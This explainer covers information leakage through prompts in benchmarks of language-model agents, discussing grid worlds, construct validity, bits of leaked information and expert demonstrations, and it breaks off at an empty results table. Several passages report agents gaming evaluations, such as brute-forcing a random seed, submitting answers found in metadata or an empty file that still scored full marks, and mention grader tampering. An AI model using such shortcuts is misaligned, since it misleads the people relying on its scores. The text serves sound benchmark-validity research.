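# Information leakage through prompts in benchmarks of language-model agents

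## Agents, grid worlds and what a benchmark score is taken to show

A language model, which takes in text and produces text, becomes an agent when a program repeatedly gives it a description of its surroundings (an observation) and carries out the action it chooses. Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. They use the scores to conclude, for instance, that a model can explore an unfamiliar place or avoid hazards. Information leakage through prompts is a flaw in such tests. It occurs when the text a model reads before acting already contains information that the model would have to discover itself for the conclusion to be justified.

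In a hypothetical benchmark, an agent must find a reward on a five-by-five grid. It is meant to see only its own coordinates, but the prompt also contains the coordinates of the reward. The agent reaches the reward in all 100 attempts. Anyone reading only the results table would reasonably conclude that the model searches well, although the agent only had to move to a location it had been given.

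*Foundation Models as World Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) openly reports results for two versions of this grid. In one, the reward was always in the top-right corner and the prompt gave its position. In the other, it was on a random square and the prompt mentioned only "a random coordinate". GPT-4, a model from 2023, succeeded in 99–100% of attempts in the first version, depending on how the prompt asked it to plan, and in 70–84% in the second. The older GPT-3.5 dropped from 95–100% to 43–49%. The agent had 50 moves and could sweep the whole grid in 24, so a methodical search would have scored 100% without being given the position. A high score alone therefore doesn't show whether an agent searched well or was told where the reward was. The gap between the versions doesn't exactly measure the effect of giving the position either, because the reward also moved from a fixed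 corner to a random square.

In a companion paper, *Exploration with Foundation Models*, the same group (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version as navigation with full information and the second as a task that requires systematic exploration. Problems arise when people use a score from the first kind of task to support a claim about the second.

### The agent loop

The word "agent" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards. There it means simply a function that takes an observation and returns an action, according to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts openly shared models. Language-model agents keep that loop. Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026), in *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*,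 had nine models steer a simulated robot through maps made of text characters, and each turn of their experiment went as follows:

1. The environment, the program that simulates the world, sends out the current map and its feedback on the last move.
2. A second program builds a prompt from the map, the last action and a set of standing instructions.
3. The model reads the prompt and replies with one direction: up, down, left or right.
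4. The second program checks that the reply is valid and passes it to the environment, which moves the robot and updates the map.

The loop runs until the robot succeeds or has used up its 400 moves.

The program in steps 2 and 4 is called the scaffold, or harness. Some sources distinguish the two terms. Hugging Face uses "scaffold" for the instructions, tool descriptions and memory that shape what the model works from, and "harness" for the code that calls the model and decides when to stop, but notes that many products use "harness" for everything except the model. The distinction matters little for interpreting scores. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. The scaffold can have a large effect on the score. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*,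 Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared scaffolds on a benchmark about reproducing published research, and one written for that benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 runs with the same models.

A model on its own has no memory between calls, so all its information about the current episode must be in its context, the text or images it receives as input when it chooses an action. Its information about the world in general, and perhaps about the benchmark, comes from training. Because the context can be saved and read, a person can check it for leaked information.

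### Who writes what the model reads

Several parties write an agent's prompt. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the prompt of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. It begins with a system message, the definitions of the available tools, general instructions, a description of what the agent may do on the computer, any further instructions from developers and users, and a note of the current folder. The user's request follows. After each step, the scaffold appends the model's reasoning, the command it issued and the command's output to the end of the existing prompt. When the text nears the limit of what the model can take in, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, so the scaffold also determines what earlier information remains in the prompt.

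Grid experiments have shorter contexts with much the same mix of authors.

| Text in the context | Who writes it | When it enters | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task, rules, meaning of symbols | Benchmark author | Before the first move | "W" marks a wall; reach "g" by a short path |
| Reply format, tool descriptions, worked examples, selection of past events | Scaffold developer | Before the first move; the selection recurs at every step | Five sample moves, one of them a collision with a wall |
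| Observation, reward, error notes | Environment | At the start and after every action | The part of the map uncovered so far |
| Plans and earlier choices | The agent itself | After its first reply | A plan that the scaffold stores and shows again |

In a small study, the same people usually write the first two rows. In a larger one, the writers may not know each other, and perhaps nobody has read the whole context. Kapoor and colleagues discovered, after paying for the runs, that a ready-made scaffold for TAU-bench, a test of customer-service agents, included actual benchmark items among its worked examples.

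Any of these sources can reveal a goal's location. The task description did so in the fixed-reward grid. In the navigation task of Sandfuchs and colleagues, the environment reveals it openly and by design, since the first map shows the goal and the five-by-five patch of squares around it. A score on that task is evidence of how well an agent gets past unknown walls to a known target, but not much evidence of how well it can find a target.

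How the prompt presents the agent's past moves also matters. The simulator used by Sandfuchs and colleagues keeps on the map every square the robot has uncovered, so the model need not remember where it has been. The scaffold in Sasso and colleagues instead supplies a log with one line per executed move, and the model must work out which squares remain. Both arrangements are legitimate, but two benchmarks of "exploration" that differ in this respect do not measure quite the same ability.

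### Grid worlds and what the agent can see

A grid world is a board of square cells. The agent occupies one cell, and at each step it moves to one of the four neighbouring cells unless a wall or the edge stops it. Cells may hold objects such as a goal, a key or a hazard. An episode is one run from the starting position until the agent succeeds, fails or reaches the step limit.

The usual formal description is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a rule *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) that gives the probability of reaching state *s′* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*). Under full observability the agent sees the state *s* itself, while under partial observability it sees only an observation that several states could have produced. In the random-reward grid, for example, the state consists of the agent's square and the reward's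 square. The agent sees only its own square, so all the possible positions of the reward look identical from the starting corner, and the agent can tell them apart only by moving. Other designs hide the map beyond a small window. Sandfuchs and colleagues reveal a five-by-five patch around the robot on a map of 19 by 21 cells, and *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a window of the same size in a game on a nine-by-nine board.

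Full observability suits the study of planning. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it so that the agent has no hidden state to track and memory and exploration cannot confound the result. A standard search algorithm can also find the best route on such a map, so researchers can grade every move. This level of detail can reveal behaviour that is almost invisible in the success rate. In one world with a key that opened nothing, the agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of attempts but picked up the useless key in 17% of them.

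Their third reason was that even the strongest language-model agents did poorly in their trials when part of the map was hidden. That no longer holds in general. In tests by Sandfuchs and colleagues, GPT-5 reached the goal in every attempt on all three maps, where random moves succeeded 3 to 8% of the time, and it uncovered 89 to 100% of the map when the task was pure exploration. Its routes were sometimes far from the shortest, such as 48 moves on a map where 25 would do. Five of the other eight models never reached the goal on that map. The known target and the self-updating map probably made the task easier. Still, a perfect score in a small, partly hidden world is now plausible, so it is harder to notice when a model achieved one by other means.

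Safety researchers used grid worlds before language-model agents existed. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a suite of them for eight safety problems. One was safe exploration, which means respecting safety constraints both while learning how the world works and afterwards. They gave two reasons for keeping the worlds simple. Simplicity keeps out confounding factors, and an algorithm that behaves unsafely on a board of at most ten by ten cells is unlikely to behave safely where far more can go wrong. The second reason applies only to failures, because safe behaviour in a grid world is much weaker evidence of how an algorithm will behave in a more complex one.

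Their scoring already depended on a function hidden from the agent. The agent received a visible reward, but the researchers judged it by this second function, which also counted safety. MiniGrid, a widely used grid-world package, has a simpler hazard. According to *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an agent that steps into lava ends the episode with a reward of zero, while one that reaches the goal earns more the sooner it gets there.

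### When a score supports a claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the term construct validity, borrowed from psychological testing, for the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence about the thing it targets. The paper describes a benchmark as a chain in which a task, such as school word problems, represents a phenomenon, such as mathematical reasoning. A metric, such as the share of exactly right answers, scores the task, and the score supports a claim about the phenomenon.

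In the opening case, the benchmark is meant to test exploration. The task is to reach an unseen reward on a grid, and a high success rate is taken to show that the model explores well. If the prompt includes the reward's coordinates, the success rate still measures how often the model reaches the reward, but the task no longer requires exploration, so the rate doesn't support the claim. Repeating the test would make the rate more precise but wouldn't fix this problem.

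The metric cannot reveal the problem either. Anthropic distinguishes the outcome of an attempt, which is the final state of the environment, from the transcript, which is the complete record of what the agent read and did. Success on a grid is an outcome, and an agent that searched for the reward finishes on the same square as one that already knew where to go. The difference between them appears only in the transcript.

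Benchmark designers do not routinely defend the inference from a score to a capability. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) says that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities.

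Bean and colleagues recommend that a benchmark measure only the phenomenon it is meant to test. A prompt can undermine this by giving away the answer, which lets an agent succeed without the ability being tested, or by omitting a necessary rule, which makes an agent fail despite having that ability. Anthropic cites a programming task that required a script but didn't specify where to save it. The automatic check looked in one particular place, so an agent could write a faultless script and score zero.

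### Two example worlds

The reader can follow these problems exactly in two small worlds. World A represents claims about exploration, and World B represents claims about safety.

World A is a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, marked S, and has 8 moves. For every episode, the environment places the goal on one of the other 24 squares, marked with question marks, with equal probability. The goal stays invisible until the agent steps on it, which ends the episode in success. After each move the agent learns its own position and whether it has found the goal.

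```
?  ?  ?  ?  ?
?  ?  ?  ?  ?
?  ?  ?  ?  ?
?  ?  ?  ?  ?
S  ?  ?  ?  ?
```

World B puts three walls, one behind another, between the start S and the exit E. Each wall has two gaps, shown below as question marks. One is safe and the other is a pit. The environment picks the left or right gap as the pit with equal probability, independently for each wall and each episode. The agent sees the walls and the gaps, but a pit looks exactly like a safe gap until the agent steps into it, which ends the episode in failure. The agent cannot go around the walls or test a gap from a distance. The number of moves is unlimited, so the agent succeeds if it gets past all three walls.

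```
.  .  E  .  .
#  ?  #  ?  #
.  .  .  .  .
#  ?  #  ?  #
.  .  .  .  .
#  ?  #  ?  #
.  .  S  .  .
```

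## What counts as a leak

A leak is information in an agent's context that helps with the task but is not permitted. Permitted information is what the agent may know if the score is to support the claim researchers draw from it. Because the definition depends on that claim, nobody can tell from a prompt alone whether it contains a leak. For example, "the reward is in the top-right corner" is a leak if researchers want to know whether a model can find a reward by searching, but a fair instruction if they want to know whether it can steer to a known place.

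### An older idea from machine learning

Leakage was a problem in predictive modeling well before language-model agents existed. In *Leakage in data mining*, Kaufman and colleagues (2012) defined it as the introduction of information about the prediction target that "should not be legitimately available". They start from an explicit statement of the model's purpose to decide what is legitimate.

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes a study that set out to predict which patients have high blood pressure. One of the study's inputs was whether the patient took drugs for high blood pressure. That makes the prediction trivial, and a doctor seeing a new patient would not have the information. The same input would be legitimate in a study that used pharmacy records to estimate how many people in a region have the condition.

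In another of Kapoor and Narayanan's examples, a model had to detect gene mutations from tissue images, and images of the same patients appeared in both the training set and the test set. This overlap was leakage because the researchers' claim was about new patients. It would not have been leakage if the claim had been about further images of the same patients. Kapoor and Narayanan offer no general list of illegitimate inputs, because deciding which inputs are legitimate takes knowledge of the field. They ask researchers to state which inputs are suitable and to justify the choice.

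"Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science" reports 294 papers affected by leakage across 17 fields. In research on predicting civil wars, every paper it reviewed that claimed that complex models outperform logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, failed to reproduce because of leakage.

A list of permitted information is an agent benchmark's equivalent of a list of suitable inputs. In World A and World B, this list contains what the agent observes as it moves and the rules of the world, including the probabilities with which the environment places the goal or the pits. Anything else in the context that helps the agent is a leak, whatever its source.

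### From a score to an ability

The inference from a score to an ability has three premises:

1. The agent succeeded.
2. With permitted information alone, success requires the ability.
3. The agent had only permitted information.

Success on a task shows that an agent has an ability if the task requires that ability when only permitted information is available, and the agent had only that information. A prompt that contains the coordinates of a hidden reward violates the second condition. Finding the reward without the coordinates would still require a search, but the agent had them, so its success doesn't show that it can search.

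For a benchmark, the premises have to be about success rates, because an agent can reach the goal by chance in a single episode of World A. Reaching it at a sufficiently high rate over many episodes requires the ability.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies to such arguments the principle from educational testing that validity belongs to a proposed interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. Reynolds also cites the testing theorist Michael Kane, who held that strong evidence for one part of an argument does not compensate for weakness in another. So certainty that the agent succeeded cannot make up for doubt about what it had been told.

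Reynolds compares the problem to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which the same observations fit two descriptions that disagree only about cases nobody has examined yet. A hundred successes with the coordinates in the prompt are equally consistent with a model that searches well and a model that walks to coordinates it has read. Only episodes without the coordinates can distinguish the two.

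In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) define task validity as the requirement that a task be solvable if and only if the agent has the target capability. A leak violates the "only if" half because an agent without the capability can succeed, while a missing rule or a broken tool violates the "if" half because a capable agent fails. They found problems with task validity in seven of the ten popular agent benchmarks they assessed.

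Many of those problems are not leaks. In the airline tasks of TAU-bench, which tests customer-service agents, an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some customers in the test ask for changes that the airline's rules forbid, and the grader counted doing nothing as a correct refusal. The empty agent had no improper information. The flaw was that an agent could pass without the ability being tested. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) uses a broader term, construct irrelevance, for any influence on a score other than the ability the test is meant to measure, which covers both this flaw and leaks.

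Discovering a leak removes evidence that an agent has an ability, but it does not show that the agent lacks it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully showing it. An agent that reads the goal's position and walks there has not been tested on whether it can search. GPT-4's near-perfect score on Sasso and colleagues' fixed-reward grid was not evidence that it could explore, but the model also succeeded in most attempts when it had to search for the reward.

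### How much a leak gives away

Information theory provides a measure of how much a piece of text reveals. Let *X* be the hidden state, such as the goal's square, *P* the permitted information and *L* the suspect text. The entropy *H*(*X* | *P*) measures the uncertainty about *X* that remains for someone who knows *P*. It is the average of log₂(1/*p*) over the possible states, where *p* is the probability of each. For *n* equally likely states it equals log₂ *n*, and its unit is the bit. The amount that *L* reveals is the reduction in this uncertainty:

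*I*(*L*; *X* | *P*) = *H*(*X* | *P*) − *H*(*X* | *L*, *P*)

This quantity is the conditional mutual information, which *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) describes as the mutual dependence of two variables once a third is known.

The probabilities must be those of someone who has only the permitted information, which can differ from how often the environment produces each state. On the fixed-reward grid, the reward never moved, so its position has zero entropy if the calculation uses the environment's own frequencies. The sentence that gives the position then seems to reveal nothing. But as far as an agent that is supposed to be searching should know, the reward could be anywhere, so the sentence removes all of its uncertainty about the position.

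In World A the goal is on one of 24 equally likely squares, so its exact position carries log₂ 24, or about 4.58 bits. An agent with 8 moves can step on at most 8 new squares, so without a leak its best possible success rate, called the uninformed ceiling, is 8/24, or one third. Any route that never repeats a square achieves this rate.

Now suppose the prompt includes the goal's row. The bottom row has four possible squares, since the agent starts on the fifth, and each of the other rows has five. The remaining uncertainty is (4/24) × log₂ 4 + (20/24) × log₂ 5, or about 2.27 bits, so the hint reveals about 2.32 bits, roughly half the information in the exact position. This is enough for the agent to succeed every time, because it can reach the correct row in at most four moves and search it in four more. The other 2.27 bits would shorten its route but not improve its success rate.

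The positions of the three pits in World B carry 3 bits. An agent without a leak must guess correctly three times, so its ceiling is ½ × ½ × ½, or 1/8. Each pit position that the prompt reveals leaks one bit and removes one guess, which doubles the ceiling. The first leaked bit adds 12.5 percentage points and the third adds 50.

| World | Text added to the prompt | Bits revealed, on average | Best possible success rate |
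|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | 0 | 33% |
| A | Whether the goal is in the top row | 0.74 | 54% |
| A | The colour of the goal's square, if the board were a chessboard | 1.00 | 33% |
| A | The goal's row | 2.32 | 100% |
| A | The goal's exact square | 4.58 | 100% |
| B | Nothing | 0 | 12.5% |
| B | Whether all three pits are on the left | 0.54 | 25% |
| B | The position of one pit | 1.00 | 25% |
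| B | The positions of two pits | 2.00 | 50% |
| B | The positions of all three pits | 3.00 | 100% |

A hint that carries more information does not always improve the score more. The chessboard hint rules out half the squares in World A but is useless, because every move takes the agent from one colour to the other. Eight moves therefore cover four squares of each colour, so the agent checks 4 of the 12 remaining squares, the same one third as without the hint. The top-row hint carries less information but improves the score far more. If the answer is yes, the agent can check the whole row, and if it is no, the agent can avoid wasting moves there.

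Researchers who study how programs leak secrets found a similar mismatch. According to *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019), mutual information is an average that suits many uses of a channel but is a poor guide when an attacker sees only one output. Many of these researchers prefer to measure how much the output improves the attacker's chance of guessing the secret. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) includes a version for an attacker who has *k* guesses. World A resembles that case with *k* = 8, except that each guess must be adjacent to the previous one. If the agent could jump freely between squares, the chessboard hint would double its chances to 8/12.

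The ceiling is usually more useful for benchmarks than the bit count. It depends on the available moves as well as the hidden state, and a success rate reliably above it is a sign of a leak. The bit count still helps show how much of the hidden state a text reveals, including parts that don't matter under the current move limit.

Neither number measures the effect of advice about method. "Never step on the same square twice" gives zero bits of information about where the goal is, and it leaves the ceiling of World A at one third. But an agent that had been wasting half its moves on squares it had already visited would double its success rate by following it, from 4/24 to 8/24. The advice is therefore a leak if the claim is that the model works out for itself how to search.

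### Exposure, use and effect

Three facts about a leak need separate evidence: whether it is present (exposure), whether the agent relies on it (use), and how much it changes the score (effect). In an audit of agent benchmarks, *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction, with the labels "expose", "exploit" and "mislead". It measures the effect as an agent's score through a shortcut minus its score on the same task without it.

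The task in one of their constructed tests was to write a program that works out which variables in a dataset cause which others. The data generator happened to list every cause before its effects, so the order of the columns gave the answer away. A program that relied on this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 before.

An agent can also use information from the prompt without changing its success rate. In Sasso and colleagues' grid, the agent had more than enough moves to visit every square, so an agent that searched methodically would succeed 100% of the time even without knowing the reward's position. Knowing it would only shorten the route.

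Whether an agent can use a leak also depends on the agent. In another constructed test, the agent had to choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The environment generated its random values from a number, the seed, which was visible as a setting. One agent tried about 200,000 seeds until it found the right one, reconstructed the payoffs and chose the best option every time. It scored 1.0, while a strategy that didn't exploit the seed scored about 0.4. In World A, a visible seed would carry all 4.58 bits of information about the goal, but only an agent that could run or imitate the generator would benefit.

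The clearest evidence that an agent can be exposed to a leak without using it comes from Shao and colleagues' audit of AutoLab, a benchmark of 36 long research and engineering tasks. They compared each task's description and files with the agent's actions, its submission and the grading. Their default agent was Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from May 2026. They found a shortcut that could affect the score in 24 of the tasks. Of these shortcuts, 11 were weaknesses in the scoring system. The other 13 gave the agent information, mostly through readable test files or settings and publicly known answers.

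| AutoLab task | Shortcut within reach | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sorting procedure for 16 inputs with as few comparisons as possible | A published procedure with 60 comparisons, which the task's metadata identifies as the best known | Submitted that procedure and received full marks |
| Train the smallest network that plays a board game accurately | The test answers, in readable files | The records do not establish use |
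| Write a fast program for joining tables | The expected number of matches and a checksum | Wrote a genuine program and did not read the stored values |
| Write a fast sorting program | Identical data in all five timed trials, so that a stored result could replace the work | Wrote a genuine program |

The paper's abstract reports "exposures and reward hacking" in 66.7% of AutoLab tasks. That figure counts all 24 exposed tasks out of 36, including those where the agent honestly wrote table-joining and sorting programs, so it measures how often AutoLab was vulnerable. The agent exploited these exposures less often, but the audit does not give a total for those cases.

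Shao and colleagues argue that exposure alone spoils a benchmark, because its validity cannot depend on the current agent declining to take a shortcut. People use benchmarks to compare many agents, including future ones. On the table-joining task, an agent that wrote the program and one that returned the stored count could both pass, and the results table would not distinguish them. A later model might use the file that Claude Opus 4.8 left alone and score higher for a reason unrelated to the task.

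The opposing argument is that individual runs can still be informative, which Shao and colleagues also accept. If the log shows that an agent never opened the file with the expected values, then it had only permitted information in that run, and its working program is good evidence that it can write one. This argument concerns what an agent did in one run, whereas the other position concerns what any high score on the task shows. An exposed benchmark can still support claims about individual runs if each transcript is checked, but it can no longer support a leaderboard.

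Individual runs are easiest to defend when the leak is in a file, because opening a file leaves a record. But the model receives a sentence in the prompt before its first move, whether it needs it or not. An agent that walks straight to the goal in World A may have relied on a hint or been lucky, and its moves look the same in both cases. A single transcript can therefore rarely establish that the agent did not use a leak in the prompt, so researchers need to compare runs with and without the text. Even for files, a finding that the agent did not use the leak depends on how good the auditor is. On a set of scientific research problems, the language model that judged the transcripts missed 9 of the 38 runs that human reviewers had labelled as copying from a source paper.

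### Problems that resemble leakage

Training contamination means that benchmark material was in the model's training data. Like a prompt leak, it violates the premise that the agent had only permitted information, but the information is in the model's parameters, where nobody can simply read or delete it. The two problems therefore need different remedies. For example, placing the goal on a new random square in every episode makes a memorised position useless, but it doesn't help if the scaffold prints the new position in the prompt.

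Sometimes an agent could have either found the answer in the task materials or recalled it from training. In the AutoLab task about sorting procedures, the metadata identified the best known solution, which was also public. The transcript contains no sign of a search, so the agent may well have recalled the procedure from training. Shao and colleagues treat the case as an exposed answer, although in their audit of scientific problems they set aside runs in which a model without tools answered from memory.

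Tampering with a grader violates a different premise, that the agent succeeded. An agent that edits the scoring program in World A can receive a point without reaching the goal, whereas an agent with a leak does reach it. A grader can also fail without tampering. Shao and colleagues found a task in which an agent read a book chapter, submitted an empty file instead of a summary and received full marks. Checking the final state of the environment more carefully will catch errors of this kind, but not leaks.

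"Prompt leakage" has an unrelated meaning in computer security. *Navigating the Risks* (Gan, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of threats to language-model agents, uses the term for attacks that extract or steal a prompt its owner wants to keep secret, and classes it as a threat to privacy. In a benchmark leak, the prompt contains information that should have stayed hidden.

### Three hard cases

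For most claims, the rules of the game are permitted information, even though they help every agent. The rule that a pit ends the episode doesn't reveal which gap in World B contains one, and without it a capable agent might walk into a pit. But the same rule is a leak if the researchers claim that the model can discover through experience what is dangerous. This fits Shao and colleagues' category of "setting exposure", in which a benchmark reveals a condition that the agent was supposed to infer, such as the true number of groups in a dataset.

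Some sentences that look like rules also narrow down the hidden state. Suppose a variant of World A never places the goal on the edge of the board, and the prompt includes this fact. The goal can then be on only nine squares, and an agent can visit seven of them in 8 moves. The researchers may count the sentence as permitted information, but they then have to compare scores with a ceiling of 7/9, or 78%, instead of one third.

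A list of legal moves is harmless in World A because it gives no information about the goal. It depends only on how close the agent is to the edge, which the agent can work out from its position. The list would be a leak only if the claim were that the model can determine for itself which moves are valid.

In World B, whether the list of moves leaks information depends on how the scaffold produces it. If the scaffold includes every move that no wall blocks, the list is the same wherever the pits are. If it queries the simulator for safe moves and includes only those, the move into a pit will be missing. The agent then learns one bit at each wall and can get through all three every time. A reader can't tell from a single list which kind it is, but can find out by moving the pits, keeping everything the agent is allowed to know the same, and checking whether the list changes.

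The agent's own coordinates are permitted information in World A, and an agent could calculate them anyway from its starting square and its moves. But if the claim is about keeping track of position, the model should supply the coordinates itself. Similarly, if the claim is about memory, the model should not be given a map that marks every square the robot has already uncovered, like the one in the simulator of Sandfuchs and colleagues. Coordinates can also reveal the goal. If a programmer measures them from the goal instead of from a corner of the board, an agent that starts at (−3, −2) only has to move three squares right and two up.

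## Expert trajectories in the prompt

An expert trajectory, also called a demonstration, is a recorded sequence of observations and good actions that a developer places in the agent's context as an example. Developers often include one for an innocent reason, such as showing the model how to write a valid command. But every demonstration contains a solution to some task, and the closer that task is to the one in the test, the weaker a high score is as evidence of the agent's own ability.

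### What a demonstration can convey

Suppose the prompt for World A includes one recorded episode. The expert walks along the bottom row to the corner, steps up and walks back along the second row until it has used its 8 moves. An agent could learn several things from this recording, some of which matter more for a benchmark than others.

| What the example conveys | In World A | When it is a leak |
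|---|---|---|
| Action format | How to write "up" or "left" so that the scaffold accepts it | Almost never |
| Rules | Walking into the edge wastes a move | If the claim is that the agent discovers the rules |
| General strategy | Sweep the board without revisiting squares | If the claim is that the agent works out how to search |
| Solution to a similar task | The route to the goal of another episode | If the claim is about tasks the agent has not seen solved |
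| Solution to this very task | The route to the current goal | If the claim is that the agent finds the goal itself |

The sweeping expert's trajectory, like the advice never to revisit a square, contains zero bits of information about the current goal. But an agent that only copies the expert's eight moves visits eight different squares and so reaches the uninformed ceiling of one third. A score at the ceiling therefore doesn't show that the agent can search on its own if the prompt contains such a trajectory.

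Suppose the prompt contains two successful episodes with different goals, and one of them is the test episode. An agent that knows this has 1 bit of uncertainty about the goal instead of 4.58. It can succeed at least half the time by following one of the two routes, and more often if it can reach both goals within 8 moves.

The solution to a similar task is useless in World A, where one goal's position doesn't help predict the next, but far more useful in tasks such as housework or online shopping, where two solutions may share most of their steps. Deleting a demonstration removes everything in the table at once, so a drop in the score doesn't by itself show which part the agent needed.

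### Copying and adapting

Developers train a language model to predict how a text continues, and a passage that has begun to repeat an earlier one usually goes on repeating it. An agent's history has the same layout as a demonstration, with alternating observations and actions. The model can therefore find the point in the demonstration that resembles its current situation and copy the action that followed. If the nearest example is slightly different, the model can adapt it, for instance by replacing "spray bottle" with "soap bottle" and keeping the rest of the plan.

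*LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, tests how well models learn from demonstrations in six tasks: chess, tic-tac-toe, crosswords, an Atari game, a simulated running cheetah and grid navigation. A control experiment measured copying alone. The researchers put one expert episode in the context and then tested the model on that same episode. They replayed the recorded observations regardless of the model's answers and scored how often its actions matched the expert's. A model could match them without understanding the task, by counting the observations so far and copying the expert action with the same number.

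Most of the models copied well on most tasks. In chess, the expert moves came from the full-strength version of Stockfish, a program that plays better than any human, and the models generally reproduced them. But the same models lost almost all their new games against the weakest version of Stockfish, which the researchers had weakened further. A chess benchmark that accidentally tested models on the demonstrations in their prompts would therefore have made them appear capable of superhuman moves.

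However, models don't always copy a solution they are given. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini failed completely at replaying a crossword whose solution was in its context, although it earned about half of the available points on crosswords it had never seen.

### Learning from demonstrations as the thing to be measured

Ruoss and colleagues deliberately put demonstrations in the prompt. Models can often describe how to play a game well and still play it badly. They may lack the ability, or a short instruction may not make clear what the task requires, in which case good examples would help. The ability to learn a new pattern from examples is also useful in itself, and robotics research often tests it.

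If the claim is that a model can infer how to act from examples, then the examples are permitted information. LMAct leaves out the rules of each task, so the model has to infer them from the demonstrations, sometimes with the help of a list of legal moves. An overlap between the examples and the test would undermine the claim, so Ruoss and colleagues made sure that none of the 100 test episodes shared a starting state with a demonstration. For each test episode, they drew a new selection from a pool of up to 1,000 recorded demonstrations. The number of demonstrations in the context ranged from zero to 512, depending on the task and the model.

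The grid task uses a 12 by 12 board whose outer cells are walls. The agent can see its own position and the target's, and there are no obstacles between them. It has 25 moves, and 18 are always enough to reach the target. The expert takes a shortest path. With one demonstration in the context, success rates depended heavily on the model and on how the prompt presented the board. The ranges below cover prompts with and without a list of legal moves and a request to reason first.

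| Model | Map made of text | Coordinates | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 100% | 99–100% | 81–86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 96–100% | 19–53% |
| o1-preview | 94–98% | 99–100% | Cannot read images |
| GPT-4o | 49–57% | 69–76% | 52–70% |
| o1-mini | 20–32% | 79–92% | Cannot read images |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25–51% | 12–27% | 17–25% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 25–41% | 16–30% | 18–43% |
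| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8–15% | 8–21% | 12–16% |

Gemini 1.5 Flash failed in most of these episodes, although it generally copied the expert's moves correctly in the replay, where the test episode was the one in its context. The two measurements aren't strictly comparable, because a wrong answer in the replay had no effect on the next observation. But the model, the board and the number of demonstrations were the same, and the main difference was whether the demonstration showed the test episode itself.

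Across the six tasks, the number of demonstrations usually made little difference. The Gemini models improved steadily with more demonstrations when they received coordinates, and the two Gemini 1.5 models also improved when they received images. On text maps, most models got worse as the researchers added demonstrations. With coordinates and two or more demonstrations, almost every move that o1-preview proposed was illegal, even though every demonstration contained many legal moves.

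When demonstrations and test episodes start from different states, a model cannot copy a whole episode, but it can still adapt one. On an open board, the right move depends only on whether the target is above or below the agent and to its left or right, so a few demonstrations can cover every direction. This is a flaw if the benchmark is meant to test whether the model can work out a route without help, but not if it tests learning from examples, because the model still has to extract the rule.

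A high score with demonstrations doesn't prove that the model learned from them. In LMAct, o1 was nearly perfect on text maps and coordinates in almost every condition, including with no demonstrations. LMAct also runs every task without demonstrations, so it can distinguish a model that learns from them from one that never needed them.

### Matching and mismatched examples in ALFWorld

Demonstrations are harder to interpret when a study uses them to support a claim about reasoning. The best-documented case is ReAct, a prompting method from Yao and colleagues (2022) that lets an agent write down a thought between actions. In *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) counted more than 2,400 citations of ReAct and investigated why it succeeded.

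One of ReAct's original tests was ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house. A typical task is to put a spray bottle on the toilet. The agent types commands such as "go to cabinet 2" and learns what is in the cabinet only by going there and looking. The game has six kinds of task: placing one object, placing two objects, cleaning an object, heating one, cooling one, and examining one. Before each test task, the ReAct prompt shows complete solutions to two tasks of the same kind, usually with other objects or places. Both solutions include thoughts, such as a list of likely places for a spray bottle. Yao and colleagues reported 71% success with this prompt and 45% when they removed the thoughts from the same examples. They used PaLM, a Google model that is no longer available.

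Bhambri and colleagues changed only the two examples and left the test tasks and the game as they were. They ran 134 tasks with each of two GPT-3.5 models, and 60 tasks, ten of each kind, with two versions of GPT-4 and with Claude 3 Opus. Their main variations were:

- **No thoughts:** the same solutions with all thoughts removed.
- **Placebo:** every thought replaced by "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step".
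- **Synonyms:** 36 names of objects and places changed in the examples, such as "cabinet" to "cupboard", while the game kept the old names.
- **Shortest route:** the expert in the examples goes directly to the object, as if it knew where the object was.
- **One other, both other:** one or both examples taken from a different kind of task. For a heating task, for example, "both other" showed two solutions to tasks of putting an object somewhere.

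The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Model | Original ReAct | No thoughts | Placebo | Synonyms | Shortest route | One other | Both other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
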